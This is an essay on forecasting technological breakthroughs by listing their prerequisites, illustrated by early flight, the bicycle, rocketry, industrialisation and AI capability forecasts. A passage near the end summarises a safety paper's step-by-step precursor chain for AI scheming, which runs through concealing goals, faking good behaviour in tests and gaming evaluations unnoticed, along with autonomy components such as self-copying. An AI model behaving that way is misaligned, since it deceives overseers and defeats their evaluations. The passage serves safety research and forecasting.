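# Forecasting technological jumps from their prerequisites, and how the method has been used on AI

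## What the method is and what it assumes

Forecasting from prerequisites is a way of judging whether a technology is close to a turning point. The forecaster names an outcome, lists the conditions that must hold before it can happen, and checks how many of them already hold. Once they all hold, the outcome is possible, but the forecaster still has to estimate how long it will take to arrive. People have long reasoned this way about inventions, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI), where the outcome may be, for instance, the point at which AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.

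For example, in September 1901 two Americans made arguments of this form about human flight and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two arguments from September 1901

On 18 September 1901 Wilbur Wright addressed the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago on the gliders that he and his brother Orville had been testing in North Carolina. In the address, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) sorted the difficulties of building a flying machine into three classes: wings, power, and balancing and steering in flight. He thought the first two were "already to a certain extent solved", because builders could make wings that would carry their own weight, an engine and an engineer, and engines and propellers light and strong enough to drive them. He cited an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground and kept up 30 to 40 miles an hour, and had failed only because nobody could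 balance and steer it. Once someone solved that problem, he said, the age of flying machines would have arrived, since every other difficulty was minor.

Wright thought balance had remained unsolved for so long because nobody had had enough practice. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer who died after a fall in 1896, had made some two thousand glides, but by the Wrights' reckoning these added up to about five hours in the air over five years. The brothers therefore planned a glider that a steady wind could hold up on the end of a rope, so that they could practise for hours without an engine. According to the accepted tables of air pressure, their glider of 1900, with 165 square feet of surface, should have stayed up at an angle of 3° in a wind of about 21 miles an hour. With a man aboard, in a wind of about 25, the angle was much nearer 20°, and they got only about two minutes of practice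 that season. One of the conditions that Wright counted as partly solved was therefore less settled than his summary implied. He did not hide this from the engineers. The Henry Ford, a museum that holds a copy of the lecture, notes in *Pamphlet, "Some Aeronautical Experiments," Wilbur Wright, 1901* that he questioned accepted data on wing design.

Simon Newcomb, an eminent astronomer, was much better known. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* that same month, he concluded that a machine able to carry even one man at will would require "some new metal or some new force". He allowed that a steerable balloon might be feasible, though he did not expect it to carry ordinary passengers and freight. He argued against winged machines on the basis of size.

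If one machine is *k* times as large as another of the same design in every dimension, it weighs *k*³ times as much, because weight grows with volume, but has only *k*² times the wing area. If the smaller machine weighs *m* and can just lift itself and a button of weight *b*, the larger one can lift *k*²(*m* + *b*) in total at the same speed. It weighs *k*³*m* itself, which leaves *k*²(*m* + *b* − *km*) for a load. The load falls to zero when *k* reaches 1 + *b*/*m*, so a machine that can lift a button as heavy as itself can lift only itself when doubled in size. Newcomb inferred that the first successful flying machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

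*They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the disbelief that met the Wright brothers, notes that Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, less than two months before they flew. According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of that article, he thought the law of size was the most fundamental difficulty. His fullest statement is in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, where he writes, "We want a great discovery, not a great invention." By a discovery he meant something like a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way of reversing gravity.

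The arithmetic is correct, but it does not support the conclusion. Newcomb conceded in the book, in answer to Alexander Graham Bell, that the law holds only between machines of the same design, and a builder can change the design of a bigger machine. He also acknowledged that a wing at a given angle will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the doubled machine needs only about 1.4 times the speed of the small one. Instead of a new metal, the Wrights used cloth stretched over a braced frame with two wings, one above the other. They adapted this design from a glider whose bracing was based on truss bridges. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights with a man aboard, the shortest lasting twelve seconds and the longest fifty-nine (Orville Wright, 1916, *The Beginning of Human Flight*).

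Wilbur was right about the remaining obstacles to flight, and nobody in 1901 had a better list of them, but he could not use it to predict when they would be overcome. In Paris in November 1908, he confessed that in 1901, the year of the lecture, he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The first flight came two years and three months after the lecture. His remark survives in more than one wording; in the version in *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he adds that he has distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since.

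### The terms

Wright and Newcomb both spoke loosely of difficulties and requirements. The method needs more precise terms, because a forecaster can draw different conclusions from different kinds of conditions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite (necessary condition) | A condition without which the outcome cannot happen by any route | A winged machine cannot carry a pilot unless its wings can lift the weight of both. |
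| Sufficient set | A group of conditions that together bring the outcome about | Fuel, oxygen and enough heat together produce a fire. |
| Enabling condition | A condition that makes the outcome possible or much easier on one route, but which something else might replace | Graphics processors made large neural networks much easier to train, though other chips can do the job. |
| Substitute | Something that does the work of a missing condition, so that the condition was not a prerequisite after all | Cloth on a braced frame did the work of Newcomb's light, rigid metal. |
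| False prerequisite | A condition that someone declared necessary and that the eventual success did without | Newcomb's "new metal or new force" |
| Binding constraint | The unmet condition that currently holds the outcome back | Balance and steering, in Wright's account of 1901 |
| Inflection point | The moment at which the rate of progress or use of a technology changes markedly | The year in which sales that had grown by a few per cent a year begin to double annually |

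Whether a condition counts as a prerequisite depends on the outcome. A winged machine needs a light engine for sustained powered flight, but a person can learn to balance one without an engine, as Lilienthal found by gliding downhill. Much of the Wrights' advantage came from seeing this. Other experimenters had spent heavily on engines for machines that nobody could control, while the brothers worked first on control, the binding constraint, and left the engine for later.

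The outcome and the inflection point can also fall at different times. A twelve-second flight met any reasonable definition of powered flight, but it had not yet changed how people travelled. Nearly five years later, *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reported that Newcomb did not share the public's belief in very great practical progress. By then he was arguing about a different outcome from the one he had said would require a new metal or a new force.

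### Ruling out and permitting

If *C* is a prerequisite of an outcome *O*, then *O* cannot happen while *C* is missing, but the presence of *C* does not imply that *O* will ever happen. The probability of *O* by some date therefore cannot exceed the probability of *C* by that date, though it may be far lower. For example, a forecaster in 1901 who gave a one-in-three chance that somebody would master balance by 1905 could not consistently give powered flight by 1905 a higher chance, and might reasonably have given it a much lower one.

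Ruling out is logically the stronger half of the method, but in practice it depends on two factual claims, that the condition is necessary and that it is missing. Newcomb was wrong about both. The new material was not necessary. The means of landing, which he thought no inventor had worked out even on paper, was not altogether missing. Wright had told the engineers in 1901 that he and his brother landed their glider at more than 20 miles an hour, lying flat, without injury to themselves or damage to the machine. (Newcomb had assumed much higher speeds, of several hundred feet a second.) Newcomb called his demonstration as complete as that of any physical fact could be. His logic was valid, but his premise about what flight needs was false. He defended it by considering one way of enlarging a machine and treating it as the only way.

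A verdict of this kind also stops applying once someone supplies the missing condition, so it needs a date, like any other forecast.

The other half, permission, does not settle when the outcome will occur. After 1903 every prerequisite of flight was in place, since two men had flown, but people who accepted this disagreed widely about how long others would take to do the same. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1908, Wright recalled that two years earlier three aviators in France had predicted that their countrymen would surpass the Wrights within three months. He still held that an independent solution would take at least five years. Both forecasts are compatible with all the conditions being met. They differ in the waiting time, the interval between the date when the conditions were in place and the date when the outcome occurred, and a forecaster has to estimate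 that from other evidence.

Wright said that the age of flying machines would arrive once people mastered balance. He was claiming that balance, added to the prerequisites already met, would be sufficient for flight, whereas a list of prerequisites covers only what is necessary. A claim of sufficiency is much harder to defend because it is false if the list omits anything that matters. The omitted item need not be technical, since somebody also has to make the attempt. Wright supposed that other men had thought of gliding down hills long before Lilienthal, but he credited Lilienthal for actually doing it.

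### How the method differs from its rivals

The same debate included two other ways of forecasting. One is to measure a quantity over time and assume that it will keep changing at about the same rate. Octave Chanute, the engineer and glider designer who introduced Wright's lecture, reported that the weight of the lightest steam engines had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years, halving about every six years. A forecaster could have extended that trend to estimate when engines would be light enough, but would have learned nothing about balance, which Chanute said had to be solved before anyone put a motor on a flying machine. The other way is to pick a class of comparable past cases and count how often they succeeded. Newcomb also did this, grouping flight with squaring the circle and trisecting the angle. He argued that people almost never solve a problem their predecessors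 tried and failed to solve, except through some means those predecessors had not conceived. Someone who grouped flight with the steamship and the telegraph would have been more optimistic, and counting cases can't settle which class is right. Reasoning from prerequisites requires more knowledge of how the technology would work than either alternative, but it lets the forecaster explain why a trend should stall or a long run of failures should end. The methods can also be combined, using a trend to date the arrival of a single condition and past frequencies to help estimate the wait.

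The method mainly assumes that the forecaster has that knowledge, which is true only in some cases. Somebody must already have imagined the outcome. Newcomb wrote that a wise man of 1800, asked to picture the coming century, would probably have included the flying machine but left out the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. The forecaster must also understand the likely routes to the outcome well enough to say what each one requires. And there must be some way to check a condition before the outcome occurs. Wright could learn something about balance by flying his glider as a kite, with nobody aboard and cords to work the controls. If the only test of a condition is the outcome itself, the forecaster can list the condition but cannot tell in advance whether it holds.

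### The steps

A forecaster who uses the method in full takes the following steps.

1. Define the outcome so precisely that people who disagree about its likelihood would agree on whether it had happened. "A machine carries a man into the air under its own power" will do; "the age of flying machines" will not.
2. List the conditions that the outcome appears to require, including people with the means and the motive to attempt it.
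3. Test each condition for necessity by looking for a substitute. Keep as prerequisites only those that no route can avoid, and mark the rest as enabling conditions.
4. Check which conditions hold already, using evidence gathered for that purpose, and record how firm the evidence is. Wright's wings were a condition met "to a certain extent".
5. Find the binding constraint, and judge whether its removal would bring an abrupt change or a gradual one.
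6. Estimate the waiting time from cases in which the conditions were in place and the outcome followed, early or late.
7. Combine the conditions and the wait into a probability that the outcome will occur by a stated date. Allow for conditions that tend to arrive together and for any that the list has missed.
8. Write down the forecast and the reasons for it before anyone knows the result, as a guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable, or more inevitable, once it is known.

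## Defining the outcome, listing its conditions and testing whether each is necessary

### Fixing the outcome

People use the word "invented" for three different events: someone builds the first working example of a technology, someone builds a version good enough to be useful, and large numbers of people use it. The later events usually require conditions that the first did not, so a forecaster has to choose which event to predict before listing its conditions.

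An invention's conditions depend on how the outcome is defined. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, that inventing something means making a practical version of it, and that anything less is a demonstration or a prototype. The conditions for a wheel that steam can turn were in place in antiquity, but those for an engine that can do industrial work were not. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam turbine in the first century, and some people conclude from it that the Romans could have run their industry on steam. Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's eighteenth-century engine delivered a quarter of a million times as much torque, or turning force, as Hero's turbine.

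The bicycle went through all three events, which Crawford (2019) traces in an essay on why it took so long to appear.

| Outcome | When it happened | What it seems to have needed |
|---|---|---|
| A two-wheeled machine that carries a rider | 1817, with Karl von Drais's "running machine", which the rider pushed along with his feet | Wood, iron tyres, perhaps brass ball bearings, the idea of putting one rider on two wheels, and an inventor with time to spare |
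| A machine worth riding for its speed | From the 1860s, with pedals, to 1885, with John Starley's chain-driven "safety bicycle" | Metal frames, wire-spoked wheels and solid rubber tyres; for the safety bicycle, small and precise chains and gears |
| A comfortable machine for a mass market | After 1888, when John Dunlop introduced air-filled tyres | Air-filled tyres, good metal parts at an acceptable price, and buyers with money left over after necessities |

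Drais reached 12 miles an hour on his machine. It was a fad in 1818 and 1819 but then lost popularity, partly because riders risked injury and annoyed pedestrians. Starley's bicycle, the first commercially successful one of its kind, came sixty-eight years after Drais's machine. Someone who forecast in 1816 that "the bicycle" would arrive within five years would have been right about the first row of the table but two generations too early for the other rows.

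Separating the outcomes also helps to separate their causes. When Crawford asked on Twitter why the bicycle came so late, some people pointed to metalworking, which improved greatly in the nineteenth century. He thinks it probably mattered for a commercial bicycle. But it cannot explain why nobody experimented with two wheels earlier, since an experimenter could have built a wooden frame, rimmed the wheels with metal, left out the gears and used a belt instead of a chain. For centuries inventors had built, or at least drawn, four-wheeled carriages powered by their passengers' muscles. One from 1774 went at up to six miles an hour. Such carriages were presumably too large and heavy to be practical, and Drais himself started with four wheels in 1813. He eventually had the idea of imitating a horse and rider instead of a horse and carriage, which a list of materials would not have included.

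Forecasts about AI also need a carefully defined outcome. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as an AI system, or a collection of them, that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. A survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues, used the same phrase for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's definition adds conditions, because "every task" includes plumbing, which requires capable robots, and "more cheaply" requires running costs below wages. A system could meet the first definition years before anything met the second, so two forecasters who use the phrase differently can disagree about dates while agreeing about everything else.

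### Building the list

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), by a committee of the US National Research Council, advised defence forecasters to write a story in which a disruptive event has happened and then reason backwards to the present, rather than start from present technologies and ask where they might lead. Forecasters call this backcasting. It produces a roadmap of the events and technologies the story requires, with signposts that analysts can watch for. In the committee's example, the armed forces no longer depend on petroleum-based fuel. Its suggestions for what might bring this about included regulation, the price of oil, a shift in social attitudes and new uses for established technology.

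Suppose the story involves battery-powered trucks. Just before the end, the army must own them in large numbers. Before that, somebody must have built batteries that can move a loaded truck far enough, and found a way to recharge them near a battlefield. Each step back adds conditions that an analyst could check today. None of these conditions is necessary if the army instead burns synthetic fuel in its existing trucks. Backcasting gives the conditions for only one route, so the forecaster has to repeat it for every other route that seems possible.

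The committee also wanted the stories to be emotionally powerful, so that officials would act on them. This may work, but a vivid story can also make its conditions seem more likely than they are. The committee had no record of successful forecasts to cite. It had found the output of an earlier forecasting platform useless, and its confidence that someone could build a better one rested largely on a one-day workshop.

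Where physics constrains the outcome tightly, a forecaster can work out an actual design. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), discusses this practice under the name of exploratory engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, argued that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before one reached space. He derived an equation for a rocket's motion, which in modern notation is

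Δ*v* = *u* ln(*M*/*m*),

where Δ*v* is the speed that the rocket gains, *u* is the speed at which exhaust leaves it, *M* is its mass with fuel and *m* is its mass when the fuel has gone. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, which is hard but possible. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh more than 70,000 times as much. (Both figures leave out air resistance and the speed lost to gravity on the way up, which make matters worse.)

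If the calculation is right and complete, a design of this kind identifies a sufficient set of conditions, though another design might not need all of them. The method's record is uncertain. Epoch AI also counts as a success Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio, television and telephone signals through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, which came about 19 years early. But it concedes that it chose its examples to make the point, and that the record might look much worse with the failures included. It would like researchers to add explicit assumptions about AI to these designs, such as how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and then estimate how long a particular technology would take. The only public example it could think of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour might be able to double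 in weeks.

Nobody has a comparable equation for intelligence, so AI forecasters rely more on experts' beliefs about the order in which abilities arrive. Cremer and Whittlestone propose a way to collect those beliefs. First, experts name milestones on the way to a chosen event. The questions should stay within each expert's knowledge. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limitations of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can say which human capacities machines seem to lack, but neither has special knowledge of how to reach high-level machine intelligence. Next, the experts join the milestones with arrows to make a causal map. Finally, they look for early warning signs, called "canaries" after the birds miners used to detect bad air. A canary is either a milestone with many arrows leading out of it or a bottleneck that every route to some important later milestone must pass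 through.

At a minimum, an arrow from *A* to *B* means that progress on *A* will allow further progress on *B*, which makes *A* an enabling condition. Experts can give the arrow a stricter meaning, that *B* is impossible without *A*, which makes *A* a bottleneck. Only a bottleneck is a prerequisite, so a milestone with a dozen arrows leading out of it may be very useful to watch even if a developer could do without it.

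### A chain of AI capabilities

As a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone took the limitations of machine learning that 25 experts from several disciplines had named in interviews in 2019 and early 2020, and drew a map of their own. They picked out three candidate canaries. One was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine. Another was the ability to use concepts for things that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions. The third was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and update. They give a reason for every link around flexible memory, so that chain can be set out in full:

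abstract representations → flexible memory → five further abilities → high-level machine intelligence

| Link | Reason |
|---|---|
| Abstract representations → flexible memory | Rich input takes up too much room unless the system first compresses it into an abstract form. |
| Flexible memory → reinterpreting old data | To revise a conclusion, a system must retrieve what it stored and alter it. |
| Flexible memory → learning from changing data | The system must modify stored data correctly as new data comes in. |
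| Flexible memory → continual learning | Learning over a long time requires the same storing, retrieving and modifying. |
| Flexible memory → coping with "brittle" environments, where rewards are unclear or come late | The system must remember what it did and what followed, and keep updating its best guess about what brings a reward. |
| Flexible memory → reasoning by analogy | To compare a new case with an old one, the system must be able to retrieve a representation of the old one. |

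The paper claims some links more firmly than others. It calls compact representations a prerequisite of flexible memory, but says only that reinterpretation "likely requires" flexible memory. The last step, from the five abilities to high-level machine intelligence, rests on the experts' impressions of what machine learning lacked at the time. If a system could match an average adult at economically relevant tasks without continual learning, then continual learning would not be necessary for high-level machine intelligence, even if all the earlier links in that part of the chain were correct.

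Cremer and Whittlestone say their map is far from definitive, and that maps are less reliable when the event is vaguer. They say people can only learn how accurate the method is by trying it and tracking its predictions. They would set a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing a real one is worse than watching a false one. The method also assumes some delay between the canary and the event. If one ability unlocked the rest within weeks, the warning would be correct but of little use. A good map of what AI lacks could also help the people trying to build AI.

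Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ask for stricter links. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) defines precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. Pistillo and Stix took the idea from the event trees that engineers use to analyse accidents at nuclear power stations. Their main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In their sketch, a system must first be able to reason about itself and to achieve goals. It can then reason that other agents may affect it, later that they have power over it and that its goals differ from theirs, and after that that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals. Next it can pursue goals covertly and fake good behaviour in tests,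 at first under weak oversight and later under strong oversight. Finally, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. Some of the links come close to logical necessity. For example, a system cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight unless it can reason that other people can affect it.

They want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about such abilities when they first appear, before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, adds that standards bodies should agree on one list for each dangerous capability, and suggests that the list could also serve as "a best-guess forecasting tool". Companies did not yet agree. Pistillo and Stix compared how three of them, in late 2024, broke down an AI system's ability to act autonomously, and found eight components at Anthropic, seven at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All three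 lists included acquiring resources and making or sustaining copies of the system. Only Anthropic listed deceiving humans, and only OpenAI listed self-improvement. At least some of these components must help on certain routes to autonomy without being necessary on all of them.

### Testing for substitutes

An enabling condition is easily mistaken for a prerequisite, as an example in the same paper shows. To explain "but for" skills, Pistillo and Stix describe a thief who wants to empty a bank vault and needs the skills of a locksmith, which in turn require a steady hand and knowledge of locks. But a thief who has the combination or has bribed a guard doesn't need those skills, so they are necessary for only one way into the vault. The forecaster has to look for such substitutes for every condition on the list. With AI, the substitute can be a person. A model that cannot copy itself to another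 computer may still end up on one if someone steals it, so its lack of that skill is reassuring only if nobody else copies it.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron applied this test to industrialisation. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that a country that industrialises late may develop differently from England, the first to industrialise, because it starts late. Many economists and historians had treated England as the model for other countries, a habit he traced to Marx's remark that a more developed country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron thought the remark was half true, since Germany had broadly followed England's path.

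*Economic Backwardness* (St John, 2024) summarises Gerschenkron's model, in which eighteenth-century Britain had capital, a wage-earning workforce and entrepreneurs, and the countries that followed lacked at least one of these. If these had been prerequisites, the latecomers would have had to acquire them before industrialising. In Germany, large banks made up for the shortage of capital, according to *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow, 2003), a review of Gerschenkron's book and career. In Russia, which was further behind, the state had to play a larger and more direct part. Gerschenkron thought that the further behind a country was, the more its government intervened, and the more coercive were the measures that held down consumption to free money for investment. Latecomers also relied more on large plants, heavy industry and borrowed technology. They industrialised without some of Britain's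 conditions, but with a different kind of economy and different sacrifices.

Fishlow notes that the many countries that failed to develop now attract more attention than they once did, and that failure was never central to Gerschenkron's theory, although he treated Austria as a case of it. A historian who looks mainly at countries that industrialised will find a substitute wherever a condition was missing, because the countries that found none are not in the sample. The German case therefore shows that capital accumulated in the English way was not necessary, but not that every country without it will find a substitute.

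A defender of prerequisites can answer that Germany needed capital as much as England did and only raised it differently. If the condition is defined by its function, as some means of gathering large sums for long investments, it held in England, Germany and Russia. Likewise, spaceflight required fast exhaust but not necessarily liquid fuel. Gunpowder could not have taken a craft into space and Tsiolkovsky's liquid fuels could, but chemists later made solid fuels with a much faster exhaust than gunpowder's, and in February 1961 an American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone. Flying machines also had to be light and rigid enough to fly, but they did not need the new metal that Newcomb said they required.

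The more broadly a forecaster states a condition to defend it in this way, the less the condition rules out. At the extreme, the condition becomes "industrialisation needs whatever finance industrialisation needs", and nobody could find that missing in advance. A useful wording covers all the substitutes that anyone can think of but is still specific enough that someone could find the condition missing. "A motor that produces one horsepower for every 20 pounds of its weight" is a useful wording because it leaves the type of motor open and an engineer can measure whether a given motor meets it.

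Imagination will not find every substitute, so it also helps to study past attempts at an invention. In The Roots of Progress, Crawford sets a demanding standard for claims that an invention could not have come before some earlier technology. People must have had a strong motive to make the invention and must have tried several times. The attempts that fell short must also differ measurably from the one that succeeded, and the earlier technology must account for the difference. The electronic computer meets this standard. ENIAC, completed in 1945, multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays, and the difference came from vacuum tubes. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum-tube amplifier was invented in 1907. Later computers used transistors, so here too the necessary condition is the function the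 tubes performed rather than the tubes themselves.

The best part of this evidence becomes available only when the technology succeeds. Before then, a forecaster can know that people had a motive to build it and that their attempts failed, but Newcomb knew this too and drew the wrong conclusion.

It is no easier to establish the opposite, that nothing stood in the way of an invention, because any small part might have been essential. Crawford described Drais's machine as wood and iron, both ancient materials. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, then told him that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been needed to reduce friction. A forecaster who finds a plausible substitute for a condition should therefore mark the condition as doubtful, and call it a false prerequisite only after somebody has reached the outcome without it.

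### Conditions that people have set for AI

Chess shows that a condition that seems necessary may not be. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat any human player would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It relied on searching some 200 million positions a second and on some chess knowledge from its programmers. Hofstadter had already conceded the point in 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that one could evidently bypass deep thinking in chess, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

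In early 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, proposed "canaries", or early signs, of human-level AI in an article for MIT Technology Review. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists three of them: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Language models have since met the conversation condition. Waymo has come close to meeting the driving condition, and its driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. But Waymo's system cannot write an article, and language models cannot drive, however much they have been trained on text about driving. Because Waymo's engineers built a system for one task, as IBM's had done with chess,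 their success is weak evidence that general intelligence is near. Whether any AI system formulates its own learning problems is still disputed, because people disagree about how much of the choice it must make without human direction.

In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, experts gave a longer list of abilities they said deep learning lacked. Some of these abilities had the following status by 2026.

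| Missing ability | What systems did by 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Language models wrote and corrected grammatical prose in many languages. | Met |
| Answering open questions about a picture | Models that had trained on images as well as text did this routinely. | Met |
| Mathematical reasoning | In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. | Met |
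| Continual learning | Developers still usually froze a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before release. Models took in new facts from documents and saved notes. | Bypassed for some purposes, in dispute for others |
| Learning from little data | A language model could pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. | In dispute |
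| Conscious perception | Nobody had a test that others accepted. | Impossible to check |

The experts could fairly reply that they had described the methods of their day, since the interviewer had asked what stood between those methods and high-level machine intelligence. Some expected larger models to close the gap, while others thought it would take new ideas. Developers have since used both larger models and new ideas. The table also doesn't show which abilities are prerequisites of high-level machine intelligence. A condition can be met without having been necessary, and the ones still in dispute could turn out to be unnecessary.

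Some of the arrows between abilities are easier to test because AI systems now have the abilities they point to. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that grammar and mathematical reasoning both depend on abstract, discrete representations that a system can take apart and recombine. Developers trained language models to predict the next piece of text without building in such representations, and the models learned grammar anyway. The condition was therefore false if it meant that developers had to design the representations into the system. But the models may have met it by forming them during training, since Transformer reports that models had to build complex representations of language to predict text so well. To settle this, researchers would have to look inside the networks and establish whether those representations have the properties Cremer and Whittlestone listed.

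People in the field have seen critics proved wrong so often that they may now dismiss valid limits along with false ones. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* makes this complaint about researchers who reject warnings that no model can predict crime or job performance. Earlier critics mostly said that a certain kind of machine could not perform a task that people can perform, and the human example showed that the task was at least possible. The warnings about prediction concern whether the necessary information is available. If what decides whether somebody will commit a crime has not happened yet, or has left no trace in the data, a better network will still lack the information it needs.

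The most prominent open dispute is about language models themselves. In 2025, while he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, Yann LeCun said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). According to Transformer, he thinks two ingredients are missing. One is a world model, an internal model of how things behave that a system learns largely by watching and uses to predict what its actions will cause. The other is learning by acting and seeing what follows. LeCun's preferred design compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes its predictions there, rather than predicting every word or pixel. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had not seen before, though planning this way has so far worked only for fairly short and specific tasks.

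LeCun's side can point to how much more experience machines need than people do. The article's writer learned to drive in 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's system has driven many human lifetimes' worth of miles and still makes odd mistakes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since a learner driver has already spent well over a decade seeing and moving. Those who disagree with LeCun can reply that language models have kept improving with scale, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that this is about to stop. Language models have also become better at breaking large goals into steps, which LeCun's supporters think requires a world model, though the models are often unreliable on long tasks.

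By 2026 nobody had refuted or confirmed LeCun's claim. People do not agree that any system has reached human-level AI, so no system has clearly got there without the ingredients he names. He still holds his view and has founded AMI Labs to build the alternative. His wording may also make the claim hard to settle, because developers no longer "just" scale language models. They also train them on images and have them practise tasks by trial and error, which resembles part of what he says is missing. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could say that its developers had added the missing ingredients, while his critics could say that it was still a language model. They could avoid this dispute by agreeing now on what would count as a world model and on a test that could show that a system lacks one.

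## Checking which conditions are already met

To check whether a condition is met, a forecaster needs a quantity, the threshold it must reach, the date it was measured, and a source for the measurement. If the threshold for a flying machine's motor is 20 pounds per horsepower, the steam engines that Chanute described in 1901 met it. Those of fifteen years earlier did not, so a forecaster relying on an old figure would have wrongly concluded that the condition was unmet. Whether language models have a world model is harder to check than whether engines were light enough for flight, because people who disagree about it have no agreed test.

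Some conditions for AI have natural units. Developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, called its training compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations). They can also measure how many operations a chip performs each second, the price of those operations, and the number of words or images in a set of training data. A forecaster who thinks that AI also needs a new idea has no such unit for it and can only ask people who know the field. The forecaster should record who made the judgement and what evidence would change their minds. Replacing the idea with a task that supposedly requires it sometimes helps, but a system may do the task by other means, as Deep Blue did with chess.

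Even a measurable condition usually depends on a judgement, because somebody has to set the threshold. Computer scientists can state exactly how much memory a machine has and still be wrong by a factor of thousands about how much memory intelligence requires. Since 1950, forecasters have repeatedly tried to set such thresholds for AI, often by comparing computers with brains.

### Turing's storage and Moravec's speed

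In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would do well enough at this test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

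Turing noted that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and thought that people use only a small fraction of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking and probably most of it to retain what they have seen. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. That is half of the 2 × 10⁹ bits he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought that programming would be the main problem even with enough storage, and calculated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the job in fifty years.

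The largest computers passed Turing's storage threshold of 10⁹ bits by 1985, when the Cray-2 had more than ten times that much. Personal computers reached it around 2000, the year he had in mind, but no program then came close to passing his test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute, three-way conversations of the kind he described. When the models were told to adopt a persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 56 per cent of the time, both well above the 30 per cent Turing had specified. The Llama model has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times his figure. A much smaller program might conceivably do as well, but nobody has written one that fits in 10⁹ bits.

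The roboticist Hans Moravec set a threshold for speed. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function he thought engineers understood best. It handles about a million image points some ten times a second. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions to find an edge or a movement at each point, so that

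10⁶ points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated the whole brain's speed at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. He also used the figure to explain why AI had disappointed people. Until about 1990, he said, researchers mostly worked with machines that ran a million instructions per second, a hundred-millionth of what he thought they needed.

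His hardware forecast was good. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and in 2022 Nvidia released a $1,599 graphics card that did so at low precision. AI also improved dramatically in the 2020s, as he had expected. But such a card is not enough to produce a capable AI system, because his threshold covers the computing power needed to run a mind but not to train one. OpenAI used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which would have taken more than thirty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second.

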